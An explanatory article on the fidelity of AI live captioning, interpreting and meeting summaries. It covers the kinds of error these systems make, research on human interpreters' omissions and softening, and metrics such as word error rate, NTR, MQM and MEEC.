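# How faithfully AI transcribes, translates and summarizes live conversation

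## What an AI mediator does, and what can go wrong

An AI mediator is a system that transcribes, translates or summarizes what one person says so that another person can use it. Such systems caption video meetings for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, translate for people who don't share a language, and write notes for colleagues who missed a call. They produce their output during the conversation or moments after it ends, so usually nobody corrects it before someone acts on it. A mediator's fidelity is how well its output lets a listener understand what the speaker said, meant and felt.

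### Three jobs, and who gets the output

Live captions show speech as on-screen text in the same language. The reader may be deaf, in a noisy room, or better at reading a second language than understanding it when spoken.

Live interpreting translates speech into another language, as text or synthetic voice. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, reserves the term "machine interpreting" for spoken translation during a live event, for immediate use, with no chance to revise. Dubbing a film does not count, because the studio can fix a bad line before anyone hears it.

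The last job is to summarize the conversation. A language model, software that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue or rewrite text, condenses the transcript into notes during the call or at the end. People who weren't in the conversation often read these notes too.

People in one conversation can receive different versions of it. With Apple's AirPods earphones, the wearer hears the translation and sees it on an iPhone, according to Apple's *Translate in-person conversations with AirPods*. The other person reads the wearer's translated reply on that phone or hears it from the phone's speaker, unless they have suitable earphones too, as Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* explains. In Google Meet, a video-call service, people in a conference room can hear translations, but Google (2026) said in April that the system does not translate their speech.

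Ordinary products now do all of these jobs. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates from more than 70 languages into 13, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which transcribes as people talk. Developers can build both into their own software, and OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) lists captions, meeting notes and mid-conversation summaries among the uses of GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Google opened speech translation in Meet to business customers on select plans on 27 January 2026 (Google, 2026). In June it released a newer model for more than 70 languages, first in its Translate phone app and as a private preview in Meet, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* now lists that model as generally available. Apple offers translated captions in FaceTime calls,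 which its *Use Live Translation on iPhone* describes as running entirely on the phone. Fora Soft, a company that builds translation software, lists other live products from DeepL, Alibaba and ElevenLabs.

### Where an error enters and how it disappears

Suppose a fleet manager calls a garage abroad and says, "Look, I'm not certain, but I don't think your people ever tested the brakes, and I'm sick of asking." The older way to translate her words is with a cascade, a chain of separate programs. A speech recognition program transcribes what she says, and a translation model translates the transcript into the garage's language. If the garage wants to hear the translation, a speech synthesizer reads it aloud.

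Now suppose the first program mishears one short word and writes "I'm now certain". The translation model receives only the text, where the word "but" no longer fits. Translation models learn to produce well-formed sentences, so this one may well drop the "but" and produce the equivalent of "I am now certain that your people never tested the brakes, and I am tired of asking." The synthesizer reads it clearly, and the mechanic hears a firm accusation in good grammar, without the stray "but" that was the one clue to the error. Transcription had already removed her anger. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hearing to Translate* that this step discards prosody, meaning the pitch, stress and timing of speech, and with it whatever feeling the prosody carried.

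*Speech Meets ELF* (2026) measures this difference in one experimental model that both transcribes and translates. When the model transcribed badly, it mostly produced corrupted words. When it translated from German to English, only about 6 outputs in 1,000 contained corrupted words. Its translation mistakes ranged from a related but wrong word to an entirely unrelated sentence. These are harder for a reader to notice than misspellings because the sentences are still well formed.

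The recognizer can also run two people's turns together. The translation then loses track of who was speaking, and *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) warns that this may invert the meaning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) says that when several people talk in quick succession, the translated speech can get stuck on one voice. It also says that language detection struggles with non-native accents and rapid switches of language, and that the transcription models may hallucinate, producing text with no basis in the audio. One developer's complaint on Google's forum, *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*, describes audio that stopped early while the written version was often complete. This is a single report about a preview version, but when it happens, a listener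 and a reader get different messages from the same model.

The newer design is the end-to-end model, which turns speech into translated speech or text without separate programs in between. Google's first model of this kind, Translatotron, dates from 2019. *High-Quality, Robust and Responsible Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Jia and Ramanovich, 2021) gives the reasons for wanting one: cascades can be slow, lose information that is not in the words, and compound errors from one stage to the next.

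*Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes the version used in Meet and the Pixel 10 phone. An encoder compresses the last ten seconds of incoming audio. A decoder uses this and its own previous output to predict the next small piece of translated audio, typically as 16 numeric codes for each tenth of a second. It also predicts one piece of text alongside the audio, which helps guide the sound. To make training examples, the engineers ran recordings through speech recognition, machine translation and a synthetic voice, then filtered out bad matches. The end-to-end model therefore learned from the output of a cascade, and could have picked up faults that the filters missed.

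It is doubtful that these models really use the sound, at least the ones tested in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026). Billa compared end-to-end speech models with cascades built around the same language model, so that any difference had to come from the handling of sound. When sorting news items by topic, one model, Ultravox, and its matching cascade gave nearly identical answers, and when both were wrong they picked the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa then removed the part of the model's internal information that encodes text, and accuracy fell to almost nothing on every task. Removing the part that encodes pitch and loudness lowered accuracy at recognizing emotion by only 3 percentage points, from about 41% to 38%, which suggests that the model retained this information but made little use of it.

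Those were small, older models doing classification tasks, and a current translation product may behave differently. Google states that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. But reproducing an angry tone of voice is a different skill from choosing angry words, so the two need separate tests.

Neither design has clearly won on content either. Papi and colleagues compared 22 systems in late 2025, all of moderate size, and found cascades the most reliable overall, though the best end-to-end models matched or beat them in some settings. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports one test set on which a three-stage cascade scored 0.646 for translation quality and an end-to-end model scored 0.838. The paper attributes the cascade's low score to errors passing from stage to stage. The quality of the parts seems to matter at least as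 much as the design. A cascade still has the advantage that an engineer can read the transcript afterwards and see which stage went wrong.

### Delay against accuracy

In consecutive mode, the mediator waits until the speaker has finished a sentence or a whole turn, then translates it. In simultaneous mode, it translates while the speaker is still speaking. Waiting gives the mediator the complete sentence but slows the conversation.

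The wait matters in German, for example, because "not" can come at the end of a sentence. "Wir prüfen die Bremsen am Freitag nicht" means "We are not testing the brakes on Friday", but a system that starts early will already have translated it as "We are testing the brakes on Friday" when it hears "nicht". If the translation is on a screen, the system can go back and change the line. Google Research's *Stabilizing Live Speech Translation in Google Translate* (2021) reports that early versions of Google's live translation did this so often that the changes distracted readers. If the translation is spoken, the system can only add a correction after the listener has heard the mistake.

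Simultaneous models therefore have to choose, many times a sentence, between translating and waiting for more speech. The model in *Babelfish* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice after every 320-millisecond slice of speech. Misiunas and Ablavatski instead set a standard lag of two seconds, and report that a longer lag improves the translation because it gives the model more context.

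Product teams compromise on how far a translation should lag behind the speaker. The Meet developers interviewed in *How AI made Meet's language translation possible* (McHugh-Johnson, 2025) found a delay of two to three seconds best, because anything faster was hard to understand and anything slower got in the way of conversation. Google's own accounts of the older cascades' delay differ, with one giving 4 to 5 seconds and the other 10 to 20. Human interpreters run 2 to 5 seconds behind on average, according to the literature reviewed in *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025). A very long lag also makes human interpreters less accurate, because they forget material and then rush to catch up. A machine doesn't have this memory problem, but if it falls behind, it still has to speed up or leave things out.

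### The kinds of error

The fleet manager's sentence contains a claim (nobody tested the brakes), a double hedge ("I'm not certain", "I don't think") and a good deal of anger. The table shows versions of it from captions, interpreting and a summary, with the interpreted versions in English.

| Error | Meaning | What might reach the garage |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the speaker said is missing | Caption: "I don't think your people ever tested the brakes." |
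| Distortion | The content is there but its meaning has changed | Caption: "I'm now certain, but I don't think your people ever tested the brakes, and I'm sick of asking." |
| Softening | The message is politer, milder or less certain than the original | Interpreting: "I was wondering whether your team has had a chance to test the brakes." |
| Tone shift | Any change in the attitude or emotion a listener would read from the message, softening included | Interpreting: every word correct, in a cheerful voice |
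| Addition | The output contains something the speaker did not say | Summary: "The garage will send the test report." |
| Confident error | A wrong output that reads or sounds as fluent and certain as a right one | Summary: "Customer has confirmed that the garage never tested the brakes." |

These labels can overlap. The last summary is both a distortion and a confident error, and it does the opposite of softening by making a doubtful claim firm. Omission is also harder to define for summaries, because they are meant to leave things out. The garage doesn't need the word "Look", but it probably needs to know that the customer was unsure of the facts and close to losing patience. A note reading "Customer asked about brakes" would mention neither.

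Small words cause more of the trouble than one might expect. Billa observes that losing one negation or intensifier can flip the sentiment of a sentence. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), annotators marked 3,154 stretches of translation where a speaker's hesitation or self-correction had caused a problem. In the largest group, the model had left the disfluency out. Readers may often prefer that, but omitting the hesitation from "well, I mean, I suppose so" turns a reluctant yes into a plain one.

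Fantinuoli gives the example of a business meeting in which the system gets figures and names right but flattens the cues that tell listeners whether a decision is tentative or final. The participants interrupt, backtrack and end up speaking English. Fantinuoli calls this the accuracy illusion, where the system scores well but the conversation fails. Confident errors are so common, Fantinuoli explains, because current systems typically output the most probable text when the input is unclear, without signaling any doubt to the listener. The paper is an argument that uses the meeting as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

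### Hidden editorializing

A change to the content or tone of what a speaker said, whether intentional or not, is hidden editorializing if it alters what the listener concludes, nobody in the conversation asked for it, and it isn't disclosed.

"I was wondering whether your team has had a chance to test the brakes" meets all of these conditions. The garage concludes that the matter can wait, when the customer may be about to take her vans elsewhere. If she had told the app to keep her polite, she would have got what she asked for. If the mechanic's screen had shown that the system had moderated the tone, he could have allowed for it. Removing only the word "Look" would not have changed his conclusion.

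Some of the changes an AI mediator makes are deliberate settings. OpenAI runs automatic classifiers on live sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks its rules on harmful content, which people on the call can hardly miss. A filter that silently swapped swearing for milder words would be just as deliberate, and it would count as hidden editorializing unless someone in the conversation had asked for it. Other changes are side effects of how a model learned. In September 2025 the model in Meet still translated most idioms word for word, as McHugh-Johnson reports, and nobody had set it to do so. The two kinds of change need different remedies, because a company can document a setting or let users switch it off, but may not know about a side effect until somebody tests for it.

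General warnings do not count as disclosure here. Google tells users before each session that the translation is synthetic, according to Misiunas and Ablavatski. That warning is useful, but the mechanic cannot tell from it which phrase the system changed.

### The problem of checking

Apple warns that Live Translation may be inaccurate and advises users to check important information, but it is hard to see who could do so in an interpreted conversation, since the speaker cannot read the output and the listener cannot understand the source. Captions in the same language are easier to check because a hearing speaker can glance at them and correct a wrong word, though a deaf reader who depends on them has nothing to compare them with. Only people who took part in a meeting can check a summary against their memory of it.

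Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how well people notice translation errors. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations and used them to choose between two photographs of places in the building. Some translations contained planted errors. For instance, a message about stepping on letters was translated as an instruction to write them. Visitors with good Spanish noticed the errors. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. The 63 who knew no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers with no Spanish had caught the clumsy wording in a pilot test. These visitors often relied on a translation because they had no way to judge it, not because they believed it was right.

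That was written text, with little at stake and the original in view. Someone listening to a live voice hears it only once. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes output that sounds incomplete or unnatural as often the easiest sign of error for users to detect. As models become more fluent, that sign gets rarer, and the remaining errors are the ones listeners are least able to catch. A human interpreter understands both sides and can ask the fleet manager whether she said "not" or "now".

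## What research on human interpreters shows

Human interpreters also omit, add to and soften what speakers say, and researchers have documented this since the 1960s. This record matters for judging AI mediators because the alternative to a machine is usually an interpreter or a bilingual relative, and sometimes nobody, rather than a perfect translation.

### Sorting the changes

*A description of various types of omissions, additions and errors of translation* (Barik, 1994; first published in 1971) divides an interpreter's departures from the original into omissions, additions and substitutions. A substitution counts as an error only if it differs considerably from what the speaker said. Barik also sorts omissions by their apparent cause. An interpreter may skip a word, fail to understand a passage, fall too far behind to catch it, or merge parts of two sentences into one. Additions include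 qualifiers, elaborations and links between statements that the speaker left unconnected.

Barik's classification was based on little data. Barik (1974), in *A Look at Simultaneous Interpretation*, describes six people interpreting taped passages between French and English: two professionals, two students and two amateurs. Even so, Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, still call the classification foundational. Interpreters objected mainly to how strictly Barik applied it. According to Korpal (2012), Barik accepted an omission only if the missing item was something like a connective or an empty filler.

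Barik used taped speech, so nobody could interrupt or ask a question. Cecilia Wadensjö, a Swedish researcher and state-authorized interpreter, recorded 20 real medical and legal encounters between Swedish and Russian speakers, with five interpreters. Dam and Schjoldager (1994) review the resulting thesis and explain its categories in *Wadensjö, Cecilia*. A rendition is the interpreter's version of something a speaker said. The examples below are invented, and all start from the fleet manager's words "I don't think your people ever tested the brakes."

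| Type | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close rendition | Keeps the content and roughly the style | "I don't think your people ever tested the brakes." |
| Expanded rendition | Gives more information than the original | "I don't think your people ever tested the brakes when the vans were in for service." |
| Reduced rendition | Gives less information | "Your people never tested the brakes." |
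| Substituting rendition | Leaves some things out and puts others in | "The brakes may need another look." |
| Summarizing rendition | Gives the gist of what a speaker intends | "She is unhappy with the work." |
| Lack of rendition | Leaves the remark untranslated | Silence |
| Non-rendition | Says something that no speaker said, usually to manage the conversation | "Could you repeat the part about the brakes?" |

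These labels describe what happened, whether or not it was a mistake. An interpreter may reduce a remark because of a memory lapse, to save time, or because it seemed unimportant. But the Swedish code of conduct required interpreters to relay what people said, as they said it, "no more and no less", and interpreters liked to compare themselves to a telephone or a copying machine.

In *Dialogue Interpreting and the Distribution of Responsibility*, Wadensjö (1995) describes a police interview in which the interpreter altered part of an answer. A Russian-speaking obstetrician had applied for a Swedish residence permit, and an officer asked how she might use her profession in Sweden. She replied that she would have to retrain, that she didn't know Swedish, and that medicine in Sweden was probably less developed than in the Soviet Union. The interpreter made this last remark vaguer, saying that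 medical development was "not at the same level as in the USSR". Wadensjö suggests that this may have saved face for the people in the room and kept the conversation on track.

The officer then asked whether "retrain" meant changing to a different profession. The interpreter answered him herself, without putting the question to the applicant. She said that the word had been her mistake and that the applicant had only meant something like learning Swedish or taking a refresher course. Afterwards she told Wadensjö, with some irritation, that she had translated the word correctly. The officer's report did not mention a change of profession, though the applicant had a chance to correct it when she heard it read aloud.

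This was hidden editorializing, though well meant. The interpreter decided what the applicant had meant, and the officer couldn't know that she was guessing. Wadensjö doesn't hold her solely responsible, because the officer had lowered his voice and said "can we clear this up", which sounded like a question for the interpreter herself. One exchange can't show how common such interventions are, but it does show that counting wrong words can miss them, since the word that caused the trouble here was correct.

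### Why interpreters leave things out

Daniel Gile, an interpreter and researcher, explains many omissions by a shortage of attention. In Gile's account, a simultaneous interpreter has to listen to the speaker (L), hold what was just said in short-term memory (M) and produce speech in the other language (P), and coordinating these tasks (C) takes some attention too. The total demand at any moment is roughly

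Total = L + M + P + C

and the interpreter copes as long as it stays within the attention available. A name, a number or an awkward sentence raises one of the terms, and something else has to give. The loss can come later than its cause. An interpreter who works hard to get a registration number right may miss the "not" in the next sentence, which was perfectly easy.

Gile's "tightrope hypothesis" is that interpreters work close to their limit most of the time, so even small disturbances cause mistakes. Gile tested this in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting* (1999) with ten professional conference interpreters, nearly all with at least 15 years of experience. They interpreted a 100-second press conference answer by Kodak's new chief executive from English into French. Gile translated its only technical term for them in advance. He counted only flagrant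 mistakes and asked at least two other interpreters to confirm each one.

The ten interpreters made 62 such mistakes, roughly one for every 40 words of the original, and about seven in ten were omissions. One interpreter turned "I don't even know these people yet" into a statement that the executive knew them well. The mistakes affected 17 passages, but in eight of these only one or two interpreters made a mistake. This suggests that those eight passages were not too hard in themselves, since most of the group would then have failed on them.

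The interpreters then interpreted the same speech again. Most improved, but six of the nine whose second attempt Gile could check made at least one mistake in a passage they had got right the first time. The executive had spoken of distributing pictures in "perhaps ways that are totally different". On the second attempt, one interpreter dropped "perhaps" and another replaced it with "certainly".

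Missing vocabulary probably doesn't explain a mistake in a sentence that the same person had translated correctly a few minutes earlier. But Gile measured mistakes, not mental load, and an interpreter whose mind wandered the second time through the speech would have produced the same pattern without being near the limit of their mental capacity. Gile concedes that such indirect methods don't amount to systematic testing. The experiment still shows that experienced professionals make serious mistakes in easy material, and that a hedge can become its opposite without any difficult word nearby.

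Interpreters sometimes make strategic omissions, deliberately leaving out minor detail to protect the main message under time pressure. Sperber and colleagues give the example of saying "electrical appliances" for "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner". They also report a rule of thumb that a consecutive interpreter should take about 75% of the time the speaker took. Roderick Jones, a European Union interpreter and the author of a widely used handbook, advises colleagues not to translate some announcements of what a speaker is about to say next. Skipping them gains the interpreter a second or two, and the audience will soon hear what was announced anyway.

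People judge differently whether such an omission is skill or failure. In *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation*, Gile (1999) gave 96 people the same three minutes of a speech about street children and one professional's French interpretation of it. Some read transcripts and others listened. They reported anywhere from no errors to 33. The professional interpreters who read transcripts varied just as widely, while the professionals who listened reported between none and seven. The number of errors people found had little to do with how faithful they thought the interpretation was. Some listeners gave it the top mark after finding no errors, and one did so after finding twelve.

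A single accuracy figure for human interpreters needs some caution. Braun and Singureanu cite an accuracy of about 98% for professional conference interpreters in fast, dense speech, on a scale that deducts more for more serious mistakes. Gile's count of flagrant mistakes suggests similar accuracy, but the two methods differ too much to compare closely.

### Mistakes in medical visits

Conference interpreters are the best-trained people in this field, but in hospitals the interpreter may be a nurse who speaks some Spanish, or the patient's cousin. For *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003), Flores and colleagues recorded 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's clinic in the United States and counted 396 mistakes, about 31 per visit. Just over half were omissions. In another 10%, the interpreter presented a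 personal view as the doctor's or the parent's.

Some of these mistakes could have hurt a child. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and instructions about how much antibiotic to give. One told a mother to put hydrocortisone cream on the child's whole body, when the doctor had meant it only for a rash on the face. Another told a mother not to answer personal questions.

*Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores and colleagues, 2012) compared mistakes in 57 recorded visits to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted 20 of the visits, untrained people such as relatives and staff interpreted 27, and 10 had no interpreter. The researchers judged that 12% of the professionals' mistakes could have affected the patient's care, compared with 22% for untrained interpreters and 20% when there was no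 interpreter. For professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the share was 2%. Years of experience made no significant difference.

The percentages depend heavily on what the researchers considered potentially harmful. They put 63% of all mistakes in that category in the earlier study and 18% in the later one, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between them. The researchers also did not assign interpreters to visits at random. But the gap between trained and untrained people is large enough that an AI that does worse than a trained medical interpreter may still do better than an untrained relative.

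### How an interpreter changes the impression a speaker makes

An interpreter can also get all the facts right and still change what listeners think of the speaker. The best-known evidence comes from American courts. *The Bilingual Courtroom* (Berk-Seligson) draws on more than 100 hours of recordings of Spanish–English proceedings and on experiments with mock jurors, volunteers who hear testimony and judge the witness as a jury would. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) focuses on court interpreters' habit of changing how polite a witness sounds.

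The Open University's teaching material on this research gives the example of a witness who says "No" and an interpreter who says "No, sir". Mock jurors took a more favorable view of witnesses whose testimony in English included "sir", "ma'am" or "miss", and of witnesses whose interpreters had made the testimony more formal than the Spanish. These changes didn't alter what the witness claimed to have seen, but jurors credited the witness with courtesy that the interpreter had added, probably out of habit.

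An interpreter's accent and mode of interpreting can also affect how listeners judge testimony. In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, a 2011 study by Hale and colleagues, participants rated a witness as more credible and more honest when the interpreter had a foreign accent. This was unexpected because earlier studies had found that certain foreign accents counted against witnesses who spoke for themselves. In *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, Hale, Martschuk and colleagues later staged a simulated trial for 447 mock jurors in Australia. The jurors viewed the accused's evidence more favorably when the interpreter worked consecutively rather than simultaneously.

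*Mock jurors’ perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* (2022) reports that an interpreter's presence changed how people saw young witnesses and their interviewer, even though the translations were verbatim. In two studies, one with 302 English speakers and one with 464 Spanish speakers, participants listened to interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old. Half of the participants heard the interviews through an interpreter. All of these results are ratings by volunteers in mock proceedings. A real jury deliberates and hears other evidence, so the effect on verdicts is unknown.

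Rude speakers give interpreters more reason to intervene. *Impacts of Interpreters on Mock Judges* (Nakamura, 2008) analyzed a mock trial in Japan over an injury case, with a script that included plenty of slang and foul language from the victim's group. The interpreters' changes, including omissions, seriously affected how the mock lay judges saw the people involved.

Speakers in the European Parliament attack one another deliberately and in public. Magnifico and Defrancq (2016), in *Impoliteness in interpreting*, compared French speeches there with the live interpretations into English and Dutch, and found that interpreters often toned the attacks down. They may have done so out of tact, but Gile's account suggests that they may simply have omitted words. Insults often depend on an extra adjective or an "utterly", which is easy to drop when a speech is fast. The listener hears the same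 milder sentence whether the interpreter softened the insult on purpose or not.

### Words or intent

Interpreters disagree about how much they may change what a speaker says, partly because they work in different settings. American law gives court interpreters clear and strict rules. Mikkelson (1998), in *Towards a Redefinition of the Role of the Court Interpreter*, traces these rules to the common-law tradition, with its juries and opposing lawyers. A jury may doubt a witness who hesitates, and it loses that evidence if the interpreter leaves the hesitation out.

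NAJIT (2016), the professional association of American court interpreters, identifies two rules in its code that interpreters most often cite as reasons for keeping to a speaker's actual words. One is that they should not comment on the matters in which they serve. The other limits them to interpreting and translating, and forbids them to give advice. Under the code's more specific rule on accuracy, interpreters should preserve register, style and tone, and convey hedges, false starts and repetitions.

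Conference interpreters more often try to convey what the speaker meant. Jones says the interpreter should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the listener's language. This allows interpreters to repair, explain and condense what was said. For example, Italians say "In bocca al lupo" to wish someone luck, and Fantinuoli points out that a literal translation about a wolf's mouth would not help an English listener. Court interpreters have to deal with idioms too, so nobody defends pure word-for-word translation. The dispute is over changes that the differences between the two languages don't require.

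Checking only an interpreter's words can miss errors in conveying sarcasm. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says sarcastically, "Oh, that was a brilliant idea!" The interpreter can repeat the words and the sarcastic tone, or say openly that it was a terrible idea. The court rule covers tone as well as wording, so it favors the first option. But if the interpreter repeats the words in a neutral voice, the complaint becomes praise even though every word is correct. The listener is less likely to misunderstand the second option, but it removes the joke and makes the speaker sound blunter.

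The same paper offers two possible versions of a sentence that calls something a disaster, with a swear word before "disaster". One keeps the swear word and the other says "a total mess". The paper leaves the choice to context, audience and ethics. An interpreter working from the speaker's intent still has to decide what the swearing was for. "A total mess" may be enough if the swearing was only a habit of speech, but it softens the message if the speaker wanted the listener to know how angry she was.

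Suppose the fleet manager tells the garage that its mechanics are idiots. A court interpreter would have to say "idiots". Jones's rule, which follows the speaker's intent, would also require that word if the manager meant it. As Sperber and colleagues report the rule, an interpreter may tone down a rude remark that the speaker regrets at once, because in that sense she didn't intend it, but must convey deliberate rudeness, bad arguments and lies unchanged.

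Fantinuoli is more permissive, counting the ability to "diplomatically moderate hostile remarks" while preserving the speaker's intent among an interpreter's skills. It is hard to see how an interpreter could do both when the speaker intends to be hostile. Moderating the remarks may keep the call going, but the garage's staff must then decide how to respond to a customer whose anger they haven't heard. Telling regret from resolve also takes evidence, such as the manager's wince, which an interpreter in the room might see. Fantinuoli notes that current machines work from the sound alone.

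The two approaches differ more over slips of the tongue. Suppose the manager says that the vans came in on Tuesday, but everything else in the call points to Thursday. An interpreter who follows her words says "Tuesday". Jones objects that the audience may think the interpreter made the mistake, and then trust the interpreter less. An interpreter who follows her intent says "Thursday", or flags the doubt in a way that doesn't embarrass her. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a speaker is excited to be in Paris and then says what a nice city Aachen is, and the interpreter says "Paris" both times.

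That correction is harmless because there is no other plausible reading. The Tuesday case is riskier. There may have been two visits, or she may have the date wrong and the garage could correct her. A silent correction would hide a real disagreement from both of them. In court it would be worse, because a witness who gets the day wrong may be unreliable, and the jury should hear the mistake. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting researchers disagree about how readily to correct speakers, and they wonder whether users would accept silent corrections from a machine.

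For the manager's call, the intent approach seems right for idioms and sarcasm, where a literal translation would mislead the mechanic. It is harder to justify for slips, unless the interpreter points out the correction. Saying "She said Tuesday, but she may mean Thursday" takes a few seconds longer and leaves the decision to the people who own the vans.

### What interpreters do when they are unsure

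Professional rules expect interpreters to speak up about their own doubts. The American court code tells them not to guess, to ask for clarification when they haven't heard or understood something, and to correct their errors on the record as soon as possible. In Wadensjö's terms, these requests and corrections are non-renditions, because the interpreter says something that no speaker said, which an interpreter who only relayed speech could not do.

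Sperber and colleagues summarize a sequence of steps that Jones gives conference interpreters. An interpreter who is unsure of a minor detail should simplify or generalize it. If the doubtful part is important, the interpreter should ask the speaker, which is usually possible only in consecutive mode. An interpreter who can't ask should admit the failure to the audience. If bad sound makes failures frequent, the interpreter should warn the audience and may refuse to go on until somebody fixes the sound. In one of the paper's examples, an interpreter tells listeners that the speaker "may have said 'revenue'".

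Listeners therefore hear about only some of the interpreter's doubts. When an interpreter says "electrical appliances" because one item on a list was unclear, the audience doesn't learn that the speaker gave a list. The method relies on the interpreter judging correctly that the detail was minor. If the unclear item was spin dryers, it might matter to a listener who sells them.

Interpreters must also convey the speaker's own doubt, which is easy to get slightly wrong. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a speaker mumbles "I think it was a 10 or 12 percent" increase. Their model interpretation reports a profit increase of "approximately 10 to 12 percent". This sounds equally cautious, but "approximately" suggests that the company rounded its figures, when the speaker was unsure of her memory. The interpretation also supplies the word "profit", which the mumbling had made unclear.

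The rules also assume that interpreters can tell where a problem lies, which is hard under pressure. The interpreter at the Swedish police station promptly admitted to an error in front of the officer, as a code would call for, but she had not made one. Her apology ended discussion of a question that only the applicant could have answered.

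## How errors of content are scored

Researchers score an AI mediator by comparing its output with what the speaker said. The score depends on which differences they count and how heavily they weight each one, so two reasonable methods can rank the same outputs in opposite order.

Here is an invented example. A customer who is hard of hearing calls a garage and reads live captions of the call. She asks, "So, um, can I, can I pick up the white van today?" The mechanic answers, "Right, so, we had a look, and, er, yeah, well, you should not drive it before Friday, okay?" Suppose three systems caption this call:

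- The reversed caption has every word except "not", so the customer reads that she should drive the van before Friday.
- The condensed caption reads "Can I pick up the white van today?" and "We had a look. You should not drive it before Friday."
- The undated caption is the condensed one without "before Friday".

### Counting words

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They line up the output with a word-for-word transcript and calculate

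WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the transcript. The call has 30 words. The reversed caption drops one of them, for a word error rate of 3.3%. The condensed caption drops 11, or 36.7%, and the undated caption drops 13, or 43.3%. By this measure, the only dangerous caption is by far the best.

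Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, give a similar example of a subtitle that trims a rambling 25-word remark without losing anything viewers need. Word counting gives it 52% accuracy, though in most countries it would pass as fully correct. They also describe an American formula from 2010 that weights errors by seriousness but has no human check. In their test sentence, the big question is "the US and whether it's about to slip into recession". Omitting "the US and" from the subtitle makes this a question about Britain, which the speaker has just mentioned, but the formula still gives the subtitle 99.95%.

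Word error rate also can't be used to compare a speaker's words with a translation of them, so in interpreting it can measure only the transcript that a cascade system produces before translating.

### Weighing errors by severity

The NTR model, which Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker devised for live subtitles in another language, relies on a trained person to judge how much each error matters:

Accuracy = (N − T − R) / N × 100

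N is now the number of words in the subtitles. T is the total penalty for translation errors, and R is the total penalty for recognition errors, where the software got a word wrong. The penalty is 0.25 points for a minor error, where viewers lose some meaning but can still follow. It is 0.5 for a major error, where they lose a whole idea, and 1 for a critical error, where they get false information that makes sense in context. Leaving out hesitations and repetitions carries no penalty. Subtitles need a score of at least 98% to be acceptable. The older NER model, for captions in the same language, has the same weights and threshold.

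With these weights, the condensed caption moves to first place with 100%. The reversed caption has 29 words and one critical error, so it scores 28/29, or 96.6%, and fails. The undated caption has 17 words. "You should not drive it" still makes sense without the date, so an evaluator might call the omission a minor error, and the caption would pass with 98.5%. Another evaluator might decide that the date was the point of the answer and call the error major, in which case the caption would fail with 97.1%.

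A long text can score well under this formula despite many serious errors. Subtitles of 1,000 words can contain 20 critical errors and still reach 98%. To partly address this, the model also requires a written assessment, whose conclusion overrides the percentage if the two conflict.

A subtitler can also lose fewer points by leaving more out. If a subtitler drops three of the nine ingredients in a recipe, the penalty is 0.75 points, but if they drop the whole sentence, the penalty is only 0.5. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker defend this by arguing that viewers who see no ingredients cannot get the wrong recipe. The same reasoning applies to the van, because the customer would probably have asked the mechanic to repeat his answer if it had produced no caption.

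Translation researchers often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2014. Raters mark each faulty stretch of text, name the type of error, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and grade its severity. With a common choice of weights, the score is

Penalty = 5 × major errors + minor errors

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* reports that the weight of 5 for a major error comes from a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, who tried weights from 1 to 10 and found that 5 gave the most stable rankings of translation systems. But MQM comes from written translation, where a missing phrase is usually a fault. Raters may penalize an interpreter for omissions when the interpreter condenses on purpose, unless their instructions allow it.

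*Machine interpreting competitiveness* itself uses a measure made for interpreting, the major-equivalent error count:

MEEC = major errors + minor errors / 5

Two experienced interpreters first divided each speech into key messages with their supporting detail, about 25 for every seven minutes. An error is major if it distorts, contradicts or omits a key message, and minor if it only makes the message less precise. A segment normally gets at most one major error, but any number of minor ones. One major error counts as much as five minor ones, which was the typical answer when ten working interpreters were asked how many minor errors do as much damage as a major one. The main results also held with ratios of 3 and 10, and when only major errors counted.

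An unweighted error count can be misleading. The same paper cites a 2026 comparison by Ioannidis, in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system working from text made 28. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were much closer, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI system.

| Measure | Reversed caption | Condensed caption | Undated caption |
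|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 3.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| NTR accuracy (higher is better) | 96.6% | 100% | 98.5% |
| MQM penalty (lower is better) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| MEEC (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

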